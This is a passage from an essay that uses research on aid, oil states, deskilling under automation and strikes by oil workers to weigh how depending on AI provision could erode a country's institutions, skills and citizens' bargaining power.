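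Officials may also start to answer to foreigners. A minister who gets two-thirds of the budget from donors has more reason to satisfy the donors' auditors than parliament. This was central to the economist Angus Deaton's criticism of aid in *The Great Escape* (2013), where he argued that large amounts of aid undermine the tax bargain between a government and its people. He accepted that foreign-funded vaccination and other health campaigns had saved many lives. But he thought outsiders could not build a country's ordinary health service in the same way, because that requires a government that its own people can hold to account. He preferred help that doesn't pass through poor countries' governments, such as research into the diseases that affect their people.

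Two well-known statistical studies support the critics. Deborah Bräutigam and Stephen Knack (2004), in *Foreign Aid, Institutions, and Governance in Sub-Saharan Africa*, found that African countries with more aid tended to have larger declines in the quality of their government and to collect less tax as a share of GDP. Simeon Djankov, José Montalvo and Marta Reynal-Querol (2008), in *The Curse of Aid*, studied 108 countries from 1960 to 1999. They estimated that receiving more aid than three-quarters of the sample for five years lowered a country's democracy score by between half a point and almost one point out of ten.

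The fall was only 0.02 points for oil income at the same position in the ranking, so they called aid a bigger curse than oil. That comparison may be misleading because most countries have little or no oil, so a country can rank above three-quarters of them without depending on oil the way Kuwait does. Their result also covers only democracy. For corruption, Caselli and Michaels cite a comparison of countries by Carl-Johan Dalgaard and Ola Olsson, which found that natural resources did more harm than aid.

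### Aid goes to weak states in the first place

Donors send aid to poor countries, which usually have weak governments already. Suppose aid has no effect on taxes, and donors give $100 per person to countries that collect 10% of GDP in tax and $10 per person to countries that collect 20%. A researcher who compared the two groups would find that the countries with more aid collect half as much tax as a share of GDP, and might blame the aid.

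Country fixed effects remove such lasting differences, but not the effect of a drought or civil war that ruins a tax office and brings in aid in the same year. Donors may also reward governments that have begun to reform, which would bias the results the other way and make aid look more helpful than it is. Researchers have tried to correct for these problems statistically, but their corrections require something that affects a country's institutions only by changing how much aid it gets. This is much harder to find for countries than for Brazilian towns, where a population threshold serves the purpose.

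In *Does Foreign Aid Harm Political Institutions?*, Sam Jones and Finn Tarp (2016) re-examined the question with more detailed aid data. They found a small positive effect overall, mainly from steady funding for governance, including courts, elections and public administration. This is good evidence against the claim that aid harms political institutions everywhere, but the average effect can be positive even if aid does serious harm in the countries that depend on it most. It is also weak evidence on whether ministries lose their best staff, because a country can hold fairer elections while its health ministry loses accountants.

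The evidence that aid replaces taxes is also weak. In *Aid and Taxation* (2014), Oliver Morrissey, Wilson Prichard and Samantha Torrance re-examined earlier claims that grants reduce tax collection with better revenue data and found no robust evidence for them. Masi and colleagues, who included aid as a control in their study of fiscal capacity, estimated that an extra $20 of aid per person, a fairly typical change within a country, would alter the income-tax share by less than one percentage point. They did not design the study to isolate the effect of aid, so this is only supporting evidence.

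One reason for the difference from oil may be that much aid never reaches the treasury. If a donor pays a charity to run a clinic, the government receives no money that could replace tax revenue. The clinic may still draw nurses away from public hospitals. Aid could therefore weaken the institutions that provide services without affecting fiscal capacity, and studies of tax revenue would miss this.

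### What donors can demand

Oil buyers rarely care whether the seller audits its accounts, but donors can require audits, published budgets, competitive bidding or elections, and can stop paying if the government refuses. They can also fund the tax office. Rwanda set up a new revenue authority in the late 1990s with British support, and its tax revenue then rose as a share of GDP while it still relied heavily on aid. In a 2019 summary of her Brazilian work, Gadenne argued that aid for building tax capacity would lead to more public investment than ordinary grants. Rwanda's experience fits her argument, but Nishida and Sakurai's result suggests that computers and training do not always bring in more tax.

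Conditions on aid work only if the donor would stop paying when they are broken. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union often supported dictators because they wanted allies, so threats to withdraw aid over a stolen election were hard to believe. Thad Dunning (2004), in *Conditioning the Effects of Aid*, found that aid to Africa was associated with slightly more democracy only from 1987 on, when this rivalry was ending. The same amount of aid could therefore do more for institutions once donors were free to insist on them. The change also helps explain why studies disagree, since Djankov, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol's data come mostly from the Cold War.

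Foreign supervision is still a poor substitute for a country's own. A donor's auditors can catch officials who steal, but parliament may learn nothing about auditing from them. They also leave when the funding ends, as it did in many countries after the 2025 aid cuts. Donors have their own interests too, so a government that has to satisfy them may become more honest with money without becoming more responsive to its people.

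### Institutions lost and institutions never built

Most of these studies concern governments that had weak tax offices before the money arrived. They can show that outside income slows the building of institutions, but the argument about AI mostly concerns rich countries losing institutions they already have. Nigeria's ordinary taxes, for example, stayed low after 2002 when they might have grown, but they did not collapse. A country that never built an institution and one that let it decline are both at risk if they come to need it, but the second will probably retain some of the knowledge of how to run it.

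Saudi Arabia is closer to a case of loss. In *The Price of Wealth* (1997), the political scientist Kiren Aziz Chaudhry described how the kingdom built a tax administration in its early decades, then dismantled much of it during the oil boom of the 1970s. So a government can dismantle its ability to tax within a few years, rather than lose it through gradual decay. But the Saudi tax office was young, and no parliament could object when the government abandoned it.

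American states are a better guide to what established institutions do. According to a 2015 study by Alexander James that Masi and colleagues describe, an extra dollar of resource revenue led states to collect 25 cents less from other sources, spend 43 cents more and save 32 cents more. The states lost revenue by lowering their tax rates, but not necessarily capacity, because they could raise the rates again as long as they kept their registers and staff. But Raymond Fisman and Roberta Gatti, cited by Gadenne, found that states relying more on federal grants had more public employees convicted of abusing their office. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that outside money can make officials less honest even where the courts still work.

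Strong institutions may also protect ordinary tax revenue less as resource rents grow. *Good institutions and tax revenue outcomes in resource-rich countries* (Chachu, 2021) tested twelve measures of institutions and found evidence that democracy and limits on the ruler reduce the harm that resource rents do to this revenue. But in the paper's theoretical model, this protection is limited when resource prices are high. An hour spent collecting royalties then brings in far more than an hour spent collecting income tax, so even a government that cares about its people puts less effort into taxing them.

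Few of the countries in these studies were nearly as dependent as a country relying on AI provision would be. In Masi and colleagues' sample, oil, gas, coal and minerals made up only about 4% of the average country's wealth. A rich democracy would start with better tax offices and stronger limits on its rulers than most of these countries had, but it might have to preserve both for decades while AI companies funded most of its spending.

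## What happens to skills that are no longer needed

People may maintain unneeded skills better than governments maintain unneeded tax offices. But even if nobody forgets a skill, a society can lose it when the people who have it die and no one new has learned it.

Suppose AI systems take over a country's power grid. A control engineer who no longer deals with faults becomes rusty within months. A trainee who joins after the change never learns to deal with them. If the company stops recruiting engineers, the profession shrinks as its members retire. Eventually, there may be nobody who understands how to run the grid by hand, even with the manuals. The rusty engineer needs a refresher course and the trainee needs a teacher, but knowledge that everyone has lost must be worked out again. Research on oil states mostly concerns people who never learn a skill, while research on automation mostly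 concerns people whose skills fade from disuse.

### Schooling in countries rich in resources

In *Natural Resources, Education and Economic Development*, Gylfason (2000) argued that countries with great natural wealth neglect education because they can live well without it. Across 91 countries, secondary-school enrolment was about ten percentage points lower where natural resources' share of national wealth was five percentage points higher. The members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, sent 57% of their young people to secondary school, compared with 64% worldwide.

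Part of this pattern reflects poverty, since poor countries tend to have few schools and little wealth besides their land. When Gylfason accounted for income in 1965, the difference in enrolment shrank to about five points. His measure also has the same weakness as oil's share of GDP, because it depends on what else a country has. Skills count as wealth, so a country that educates its people lowers the natural share of its wealth without having any less oil. Gylfason acknowledged a similar bias in his results on economic growth but thought it was small, because other measures of resource wealth produced similar findings.

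*Natural Resource Abundance and Human Capital Accumulation* (Stijns, 2001) found the opposite for mineral wealth. Across 102 countries from 1970 to 1999, those with more mineral wealth educated their people more, and an extra dollar of rent led to five cents of extra education spending a year. This fits the earlier model, in which an advance of oil money lets a selfish ruler build schools that will pay for themselves in taxes. Gylfason's result may be due more to farmland, which his measure includes and which brings a government little rent.

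Most later studies agree with Gylfason. In a survey of this research, *The effects of natural resources on human capital accumulation*, Mousavi and Clark (2021) found that most studies report harm to education and health, though a substantial minority report mixed or good effects. Brookings' *Are natural resources a curse, a blessing, or a double-edged sword* suggests how both could be right. In more than 100 countries, resource wealth in the 1970s directly increased later education, but it also weakened institutions, which reduced education. Rent alone therefore doesn't reliably reduce education. Enrolment is also a crude measure of skill, since it doesn't show what pupils learned or whether they could do practical work such as running a dairy.

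### Schooling lost and schooling postponed

A resource boom can also draw teenagers out of school by offering them jobs. In the 1970s, rising oil prices set off a coal boom in the Appalachian mountains of the eastern United States, where most miners had not finished high school. *Tight Labor Markets and the Demand for Education* (Black, McKinnish and Sanders, 2005) compared counties in Kentucky and Pennsylvania that had large coal reserves with counties that had little or none. Over the decade, hourly pay in coal areas rose by $3.85 more than elsewhere for men who had left school after tenth grade but by only $1.08 more for men with a high school diploma, so a diploma added much less to a man's pay than before.

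Each 10% rise in earnings caused by the coal boom cut high school enrolment by about 5 to 7%, for example from 70% of teenagers to about 66%. Enrolment in the grades below hardly changed, so the drop is unlikely to have come from richer families moving their children to private schools. The effect in rural Pennsylvania alone was smaller and could have been due to chance. When the coal industry collapsed in the 1980s, dropouts lost their pay advantage and enrolment recovered.

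That recovery shows that later teenagers stayed in school, but county figures can't show whether the earlier dropouts went back. *Long Term Consequences of Natural Resource Booms for Human Capital Accumulation* (Emery, Ferrer and Green, 2011) followed people who were of school age before, during and after the 1973 to 1981 oil boom in the Canadian province of Alberta. The boom may have changed when people studied, but it did not reduce how much education they eventually got.

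*Natural Resource Booms, Human Capital, and Earnings* (Kovalenko, 2023) follows individual students from school into work, using records on every public school pupil in Texas. The boom in fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas from shale, reduced high school graduation by 1.1 percentage points. The whole decline came from the weakest students, and college enrolment did not change. At 24 and 25, these students were still earning more than similar students from areas without fracking. Leaving school seems to have been a reasonable choice for them, and Texas lost few future engineers or doctors.

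These booms made unskilled work more valuable, whereas AI would probably make both skilled and unskilled work less valuable. Suppose a dropout earns $20,000 a year and a graduate $30,000. Another year of school costs the student $20,000 in lost pay, and a diploma adds $10,000 to each later year's pay. If AI cuts both wages by nine-tenths, the year of school costs $2,000 and the diploma adds $1,000 a year. School is as good a financial investment as before, but studying still takes as much effort, and some students will not make that effort for $1,000 a year. If AI cuts the graduate's pay by a larger percentage than the dropout's, school also becomes a worse financial investment.

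The coal and oil studies offer some reassurance, because people pursued education again once it paid. In a country that depends on AI provision, education might not pay again until the supply failed, and by then the country would need people who were already trained.

### Citizens and foreign workers in the Gulf

In the Gulf monarchies, most employed citizens work for the state, and foreigners hold most private-sector jobs. In Kuwait, about 80% of employed citizens had government jobs in June 2026, and foreigners made up 96.4% of the private workforce, according to GPA's *Public-private employment divide persists* (2026). In Qatar, foreigners held 99.4% of private-sector jobs in 2024, according to official figures collected in GLMM's *GCC*.

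Hertog (2014) argued in *Arab Gulf States* that the prospect of a government job changes what citizens bother to learn. Many choose degrees in the humanities or Islamic studies that private employers have little use for, and men in particular do badly at school. Companies also have little reason to train citizens, who can leave whenever they like, whereas most foreign workers could not change jobs without their employer's consent under the sponsorship system.

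This is evidence of people never learning certain skills, more than of people losing them. Few Kuwaitis had been hospital technicians or crane operators before the oil boom, so Kuwait's experience can't show how quickly a country like Germany would lose workers with these skills.

The Gulf may show more about what happens when the money runs short. *The End of the Old Social Contract in the Gulf* (Hertog, 2023) describes how young people in Bahrain, Oman and Saudi Arabia can no longer count on a government job. They have to compete with migrants who accept much lower pay. The typical Bahraini in a private job earned 462 dinars a month in 2022, compared with 733 in government. This is closer to displacement than anything these young people's parents experienced, because migrants will do the same work for less.

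Many of them have taken private jobs anyway. Figures that GLMM collected imply that the number of Saudis in such jobs rose from about 1.7 million in 2015 to 2.4 million in 2024, though the official source of the data changed during that period. In Oman, the number of citizens in private jobs rose by 138% between 2003 and 2010. The government had subsidised their training and made it easier for foreigners to change employers, which reduced the cost advantage of hiring foreigners.

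In February 2011, the Omani government announced 35,000 new public jobs, and about 37,000 Omanis reportedly quit private-sector jobs to apply. So a large part of the Gulf's apparent lack of skills is a preference for better jobs, and it can change within a few years. But the newcomers had foreign colleagues to teach them and existing companies that kept running while they learned, and people would have neither in a sudden AI outage.

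### Taking over when the machine fails

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who studied the operators of industrial plants, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why losing skills matters most in an emergency. Designers automate what they can and leave people to watch the machine and take over if it fails, so operators get no practice while everything goes well. When something does go wrong, the plant behaves strangely and operators need more skill than usual, but they have less because they are out of practice.

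An operator who takes over also starts without a feel for what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in up to half an hour before their shift to get this feel. Operators can't easily get it by watching an automated plant, because people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a screen where almost nothing happens.

Bainbridge also saw that the first years of automation could be misleading. The operators had once done the work by hand, so the plants were relying on skills that the next generation would never acquire. Classroom teaching of theory would not replace those skills, since people forget knowledge they have never used. She concluded that the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would get the least practice on the job. Similarly, a country that tested its readiness five years after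 adopting AI provision could pass because its people still had skills they had learned before the change.

Some skills fade faster than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, mostly in aircraft with a computer that handled navigation. Only two ever practised with neither the autopilot nor the display that tells a pilot how to move the controls. None practised navigating by radio beacon without the computer.

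The pilots could still fly by hand. While descending towards the airport, they missed 15% of their assigned speeds without the automated aids and 8% with the autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance. They had much more trouble with the thinking that computers usually did for them, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and deciding what to do next. When they flew by hand and missed an altitude on the way down, the average error was 732 feet if the computer handled the route and 4,686 feet if they also had to navigate. They also struggled to recognise faulty instruments after the researchers secretly switched off the warnings.

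A 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer had found the same division among pilots who did not fly for four months. Casner and colleagues add that pilots who let their minds wander while the automation was on did worse on the mental tasks, which suggests that supervising a machine attentively may preserve some skill. But the study had only 16 volunteers and no test from before they used automation, so it can't show how much skill each of them had lost. It suggests that retired power grid engineers might still know which switches to throw but have trouble identifying the fault.

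A study of doctors in Poland, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), seemed to show a much faster decline. It covered four clinics that had begun using AI to spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months afterwards.

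A fall of six percentage points would mean many missed growths, and it is probably not due to chance. But the study did not randomly assign patients to be examined with AI, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The clinics also became much busier. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and hurried doctors miss more. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. Since AI usually helps doctors find more, something besides lost skill had probably changed. It would also be surprising if such experienced doctors forgot how to recognise an adenoma in three months. They may have got used to waiting for the AI to point out adenomas, a habit that might disappear after a few weeks without it.

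### Learning with AI's help

Experienced pilots and doctors already have skills they could lose. Experiments with learners can show whether people acquire a skill in the first place, and in these experiments researchers have been able to choose at random who gets AI.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. In four maths lessons, some pupils practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised scores on the practice problems by 48%, and the hint version raised them by 127%. All the pupils then took an exam without AI. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% worse than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the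 hint version did about as well as those who had practised without it.

The ordinary chatbot got only about half the problems right, so some pupils may have learned its mistakes. A model from 2026 would make far fewer mistakes, but it would also give pupils less reason to check its work, and checking is one way to learn.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), two researchers working with Anthropic, ran a similar test on people who already had a related skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, they asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a software library they had never used. All of them knew the programming language, and half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. On a quiz straight afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding and fixing errors. The programmers without AI had made more errors and had to fix them, which probably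 taught them how. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

Programmers who had the assistant write the code mostly scored below 40%, while those who asked it to explain things scored 65% or more. But the programmers chose how to use it, so the more curious ones might have scored well anyway. The experiment was also small and lasted about an hour. Over a year of real work, a programmer who learned little on the first day might catch up, or might fall further behind by delegating every day.

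AI can also teach very well. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning*, gave 194 Harvard physics students one lesson in class and another at home with an AI tutor designed by the instructors. Students learned more than twice as much from the tutor, in less time. The study compared the tutor with good teaching at a leading university, but it covered only two lessons, with a test right after each.

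Together, these experiments show that AI does not by itself stop people from learning. People seem to learn when they still do the difficult part themselves, and that depends largely on whether they want to. Professional Go players are a good example. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves played between 1950 and 2021 and found that players' decisions improved markedly after AI surpassed the best humans in 2016. Spectators want to watch people play, so professionals must compete without AI and have every reason to learn from it. A hospital or a power company mainly wants the result, and has no such reason to insist that people produce it.

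### When a profession stops recruiting

A profession can die out even if all its members keep their skills. Suppose a country has 4,000 grid engineers, spread evenly in age from 25 to 65, and stops hiring. After ten years it still has 3,000, who could probably manage in an emergency. After twenty it has 2,000, and the youngest is 45. After forty it has none, although no employer decided to abolish the profession. The time it would take to train replacements depends partly on how many engineers are left to teach them.

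Firms appear to have begun hiring fewer beginners. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records covering millions of American workers and found that, from late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, fell by 13% relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. One would expect this if AI replaces what beginners learn in college more easily than what older workers know from experience. But interest rates rose in the same period, and technology companies were cutting back after overhiring during the pandemic, so AI may not explain the whole fall. It is also far too early to tell whether these occupations will run short of experienced people.

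### Tasmania and the number of people who practise

The best-known argument that a whole society can lose its knowledge comes from Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a much simpler set of tools than people on the mainland. Archaeologists have found that the Tasmanians' ancestors made bone tools and ate fish, but later stopped doing both. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004) attributed the loss to the island's small population of about 4,000.

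In his model, each generation tries to copy its most skilled member. Most copies turn out worse than the original, but they vary, and once in a while somebody does better. A larger group has more chances of producing such a person. If N people try to learn the skill, average skill changes in each generation by

V × (ln N + 0.58) − L.

L is how far a typical copy falls short, V is how much copies vary, and ln N is the natural logarithm of N, which grows more slowly as N rises. For a difficult skill, with L at 8 and V at 1, average skill rises by about 0.9 points per generation with 4,000 learners and falls by about 0.5 with 1,000. The break-even number is about 1,700. For an easy skill, with L at 5, it is only about 80. So a group that shrinks or becomes isolated should lose its most difficult skills first.

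If the model is right, a large population protects a skill less than one might expect, because N counts only the people who try to learn it. A country of five million in which 300 people learn to run a grid by hand has an N of 300, which is lower than Tasmania's.

Critics doubt that this is what happened in Tasmania. Dwight Read (2006), in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill*, argued that hunter-gatherers' tools depend on their environment rather than the size of their population. Tasmanians may have stopped fishing because seals and shellfish gave them more food for their effort, in which case they had no use for fishing gear. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population Size Does Not Explain Past Changes in Cultural Complexity*, found the wider evidence for the theory weak and questioned whether people learn by copying only the most skilled. Laboratory games give the theory some support.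 Derex and colleagues (2013), in *Experimental Evidence for the Influence of Group Size on Cultural Complexity*, found that larger groups were better at keeping a complicated design for a fishing net. This shows that group size can matter, but it is little evidence of what happened in prehistoric Tasmania.

For AI provision, it may not matter much who is right. If Read is right, the Tasmanians dropped skills because they no longer needed them, which is what people worry will happen with AI. But Tasmania is a poor guide to how quickly skills disappear, because bone tools took thousands of years to vanish there and the argument about AI concerns decades.

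### Records and AI tutors

Unlike the Tasmanians, who had no writing, a modern country has textbooks, videos and engineering drawings, which AI tutors could explain to anyone who asked. This is a strong argument against the claim that knowledge itself would vanish. But these resources would help much less with the other kinds of loss, because an outage leaves no time for thousands of people to study, and Bainbridge's operators could not have learned to control a plant by reading about it.

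Records can also become wrong without anyone noticing if nobody depends on them. By 1800 the British navy knew that lemon juice prevented scurvy. In the 1860s it switched to West Indian limes, whose juice contains much less vitamin C. Steamships had by then made most voyages so short that sailors rarely went without fresh food for long, so the weaker juice seemed to work, and nobody noticed that the navy's records no longer matched the juice it was using. An Arctic expedition that set out in 1875 carried lime juice but still suffered badly from scurvy. Some doctors then decided that the old remedy had never worked, and blamed scurvy on tainted tinned meat.

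An AI tutor could help with this by setting trainees realistic faults to solve and checking whether the manuals still match the equipment. It would be little use in an outage if it ran in the same data centres as everything else, though a country could keep copies on separate machines. People would still have to spend years training for work that the AI did better, and most would need a reason to do that.

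## Bargaining power and who can stop the supply

A person can keep a skill by practising it, but bargaining power depends on what somebody else needs. Workers can withhold labour, some taxpayers can withhold money, recruits can refuse to serve, and anyone can disobey an order. Their gains depend on how much their refusal harms the ruler or firm, and for how long.

Suppose a strike costs a government $20 million a day and the government needs 60 days to replace the strikers. Giving in saves it money if their demands cost less than $1.2 billion. If it can replace them in five days, the most it would pay falls to $100 million, even though their work is the same. The strikers also need enough savings or outside help to hold out until the government could replace them.

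Being useful to an economy is different from being able to stop it. A country may gain more from its 200,000 nurses and teachers than from the 500 people who control its power grid, but those 500 could halt the economy in an afternoon. Even they would have little power if the government had others ready to take over. Strikes shut down almost all oil production in Iran in 1978 and in Venezuela in 2002, but Iran's ruler fell while Venezuela's emerged stronger.

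### The oil strike that helped bring down the Shah

Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, the Shah of Iran, had plenty of oil money and a feared secret police. Mass demonstrations against him began in January 1978, but on 28 September the US Defense Intelligence Agency still expected him to rule for another ten years. According to the historian Peyman Jafari in *Oil, labour and revolution in Iran* (2018), the Shah held on to power until strikes in the oil industry paralysed the state.

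Oil companies employed only about 2.3% of Iran's 3.54 million workers, or 4.5% including subcontractors' staff, according to Jafari's *The Imam, the strikers and the black, black oil*. The first strikes began in September 1978 and ended after officials made concessions. Workers struck again in October, and by the end of the month they were demanding the release of political prisoners and an end to martial law. One walkout by 37,000 workers cut output from 6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million and cost the government about $60 million a day, according to Time's *A grim week of strikes, slowdowns and lingering discontent*.

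The government failed to restore oil production by force. Soldiers made workers in two oilfields continue at bayonet point, but those workers joined the strike in mid-December. When officials threatened to dismiss strikers, more than 6,000 oil workers resigned. Output fell from 5.8 million barrels a day in July 1978 to 445,000 in January 1979 (Verleger, 1979, *The U.S. Petroleum Crisis of 1979*). The army and the ministries ran short of fuel.

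Ordinary people also ran short of fuel, in the middle of winter. Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, the exiled cleric who led the opposition, worried that the Shah would use the shortage to justify a crackdown. In late December he set up a committee to persuade some strikers to produce fuel for use within Iran. Volunteers based in mosques distributed it, sometimes giving it free to poor families. This let the strike keep hurting the government while doing less harm to the strike's supporters. The Shah left Iran on 16 January, and the monarchy fell on 11 February, when the army's commanders declared themselves neutral.

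Nobody can say whether the Shah would have survived without the oil strike, since millions were demonstrating and workers in many other industries had also stopped work. Jafari, who thinks it was crucial, knows of no other oil strike that did so much to decide a revolution. The strike brought the oil workers little lasting power. They asked for a seat on the council preparing to take over the government, but had no national organisation that could insist on one, as Jafari (2021) explains in *Centrality of class independence*. The new rulers banned the workers' committees in early 1982.

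### The oil strike that Hugo Chávez survived

Managers of Venezuela's state oil company, PDVSA, had been fighting President Hugo Chávez for control of the company. In December 2002 they joined a general strike that business and labour leaders had called to force him out. About 90% of PDVSA's workers took part, according to MEED's *Oil price goes Caracas*. Output fell from 3.2 million barrels a day to 340,000, and outside companies produced half of what remained, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *PDVSA workers oppose takeover of PDVSA by Chávez*. MercoPress' *Venezuela's oil production returning to normal* (2003) gives a lower minimum of 150,000.

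This should have been a powerful threat, because oil had funded half the government's budget. Estimates of the strike's cost range from $6 billion for the whole country to $20 billion for the oil industry alone. But Chávez did not give in. The government banned the strike, and the Supreme Court ordered the strikers back to work. When they refused, PDVSA dismissed more than 18,000 of them, close to half its workforce, according to Human Rights Watch's *Organized Labor*. The company also told its contractors not to hire them.

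Soldiers had tried to restart production in December with little success. Chávez did better with retired staff, foreign contractors and employees who had refused to strike. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Venezuelan Oil Output Close to Normal After Strike* (2003) that one engineer at the huge Paraguaná refinery came out of retirement after queuing five days for petrol. By March the refinery was making enough petrol for the country with 55% of its earlier staff. The government said national output was back to 3 million barrels a day, while strikers and independent analysts put it at about 2 million, but either amount was enough to keep Chávez in office.

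The Venezuelan strike probably failed where the Iranian one succeeded because Chávez could find skilled replacements. About 5,000 managers and executives formed the core of the Venezuelan strike, according to CorpWatch's *Venezuela*, and many lower-ranking employees were willing to work without them. In Iran, manual and office workers struck together, and after the revolution their committees showed they could run the oilfields without their top managers or the 800 foreign technicians. The size of the stoppage can't explain the different outcomes, because output fell by roughly nine-tenths or more in both countries.

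Chávez also had more political support than the Shah. Many poor Venezuelans backed him, and loyal soldiers had returned him to office after a coup in April 2002. The Shah faced a much broader revolt and couldn't be sure his army would obey him. We can't tell from two cases whether replacement workers or political support mattered more. Each probably helped the other, since people who support a ruler are more willing to replace strikers.

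PDVSA defeated the strike but lost skilled staff. Paraguaná had 86 engineers in daily operations before the strike and five in March 2003. The company's worst shortages were in exploration, sales and product development, where the damage would appear later. A ruler can therefore defeat a strike by people whose knowledge the country still needs, as long as the supply recovers before he loses power.

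### Coal miners, oil workers and Mitchell's critics

The political theorist Timothy Mitchell argued in *Carbon Democracy* (2011) that workers' power depends on how energy moves. Coal gave workers unusual power because digging it up and moving it along a few railway lines took large numbers of them. A strike by miners or railway workers could stop factories across a country. In a passage quoted in *Democracy and fossil fuels*, Mitchell writes that people had long wanted a more secure life but until then had lacked a way to make the powerful listen.

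Oil needs fewer workers than coal, and most of them work above ground, where managers can watch them. Pumps and pipelines move much of it, and if workers close one port, a tanker can sail to another. Governments also chose oil partly to depend less on miners. Before the First World War, the British navy relied on high-quality coal from South Wales, where miners were striking. Winston Churchill, who ran the navy, saw this as a danger and moved the fleet towards oil, according to Energy Transition's *McJihad* (2017). Oil also made ships faster, so strikes were not the only reason, but the example shows that a government can respond to workers' power by changing the technology that power depends on.

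According to Energy Humanities' *Forum on Carbon Democracy Part 4*, Mitchell dismissed much of the research on the resource curse because it studies oil money instead of oil. This criticism of revenue studies is fair, since two governments with equal oil rents could face workers with very different power to interrupt that income.

Mitchell's evidence for the link to democracy is weaker. Truthout's *How Coal Brought Us Democracy and Oil Ended It* cites figures from his book showing that American coal miners struck about three times as often as the average for workers in major industries between 1881 and 1905. That shows the miners were militant, but most white American men could already vote by then. Labban (2013), in *Book Review*, objects that Mitchell argues at length that forms of energy determine politics and then denies it. Iran is also a problem for any strong version of the theory,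 because its oil workers did what Mitchell thought coal miners were better placed to do.

AI provision would share features of both coal and oil. Data centres need power lines and a few kinds of chip, so there are points where someone could stop the supply, as on a coal railway. But few people would work at those points, and a company could move computing from one data centre to another, much as an oil company reroutes a tanker.

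### Why Oman's ruler shared the oil money

People without a vital job can still threaten to overthrow a ruler. Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both desperately poor in the 1970s, and both had resource rents of just over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea it fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained in abject poverty while the president's small circle kept the oil money.

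In *From Rents to Welfare*, Eibl and Hertog (2023) argue that rulers of oil states share the revenue when an organised movement with mass support threatens to take over the central government. Without such a threat, Eibl and Hertog expect a small elite to keep most of the money. A separatist movement has less effect, because better schools are unlikely to satisfy people who want their own state, and the ruler usually sends in the army instead.

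Oil income alone did not lead Oman's Sultan Said to spend much on health or education. The income began in the 1960s, during his rule, but his 1968 budget gave 75% to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education. He told British diplomats that they had lost India because they had educated its people. A left-wing rebellion began in the southern region of Dhofar in 1965 and later aimed to liberate the whole country. In 1970 another group attacked army posts in the north, and Said's son Qaboos then overthrew him with British help.

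Qaboos and the British thought development would prevent a revolution. Oman had three schools in 1970 and 68 in 1973, and the number of clinics rose from 13 to 29. Qaboos could also afford to fight the rebels. In 1975 he still spent 45% of a much larger budget on defence and security. British diplomats reported that better government was winning some rebels over. By 1976 his forces had defeated the rest.

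The British advisers and the quarrel within the ruling family make Oman an unusual case, so Eibl and Hertog also compared countries around the world that faced such a movement with weighted mixes of countries that did not. In oil-rich countries, secondary-school enrolment was about 15 percentage points higher in the 15 years after the threat appeared than it would otherwise have been. Access to education and health care also became more equal, though the results for primary schools were mixed. Eibl and Hertog found no consistent improvement in countries without much oil, where governments had less money to spend on both schools and soldiers.

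These movements did not arise at random, and a government that was already changing could have provoked one. But the Omani records include private conversations in which Qaboos linked development to his own survival, which makes the explanation more convincing than the statistics alone would. He behaved much like the ruler in the earlier model who pays for clinics to stay in power.

### Mass armies, votes and taxes on the rich

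Rulers have also needed people to fight for them. The sociologist Stanislav Andreski argued in *Military Organization and Society* (1954) that inequality tends to shrink when a larger share of the population serves in the armed forces. Britain seems to fit this pattern. Before the First World War, about 40% of its men could not vote, including many of the soldiers it later sent to fight. In 1918 Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, and to men aged 19 or over who had served. It also took the vote away from many conscientious objectors for five years.

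In *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that countries that raised mass armies for the First World War increased their top income tax rates much more than countries that did not. The top American rate rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. Scheve and Stasavage think people demanded higher taxes on the rich as compensation, because the state was conscripting ordinary men while some of the rich profited from the war. Governments also badly needed money and, after 1917, feared revolution, so military service may explain only part of the increase.

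The connection with voting is less consistent. Prussia conscripted men throughout the nineteenth century but until 1918 gave more weight to the votes of men who paid more tax. Russia introduced general conscription in 1874 and had no elected national parliament until after the revolution of 1905. Black Americans fought in both world wars while southern states kept most of them from voting. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, though it did not need them as soldiers. Needing soldiers may have made rulers more willing to extend the vote, but it was neither necessary nor sufficient.

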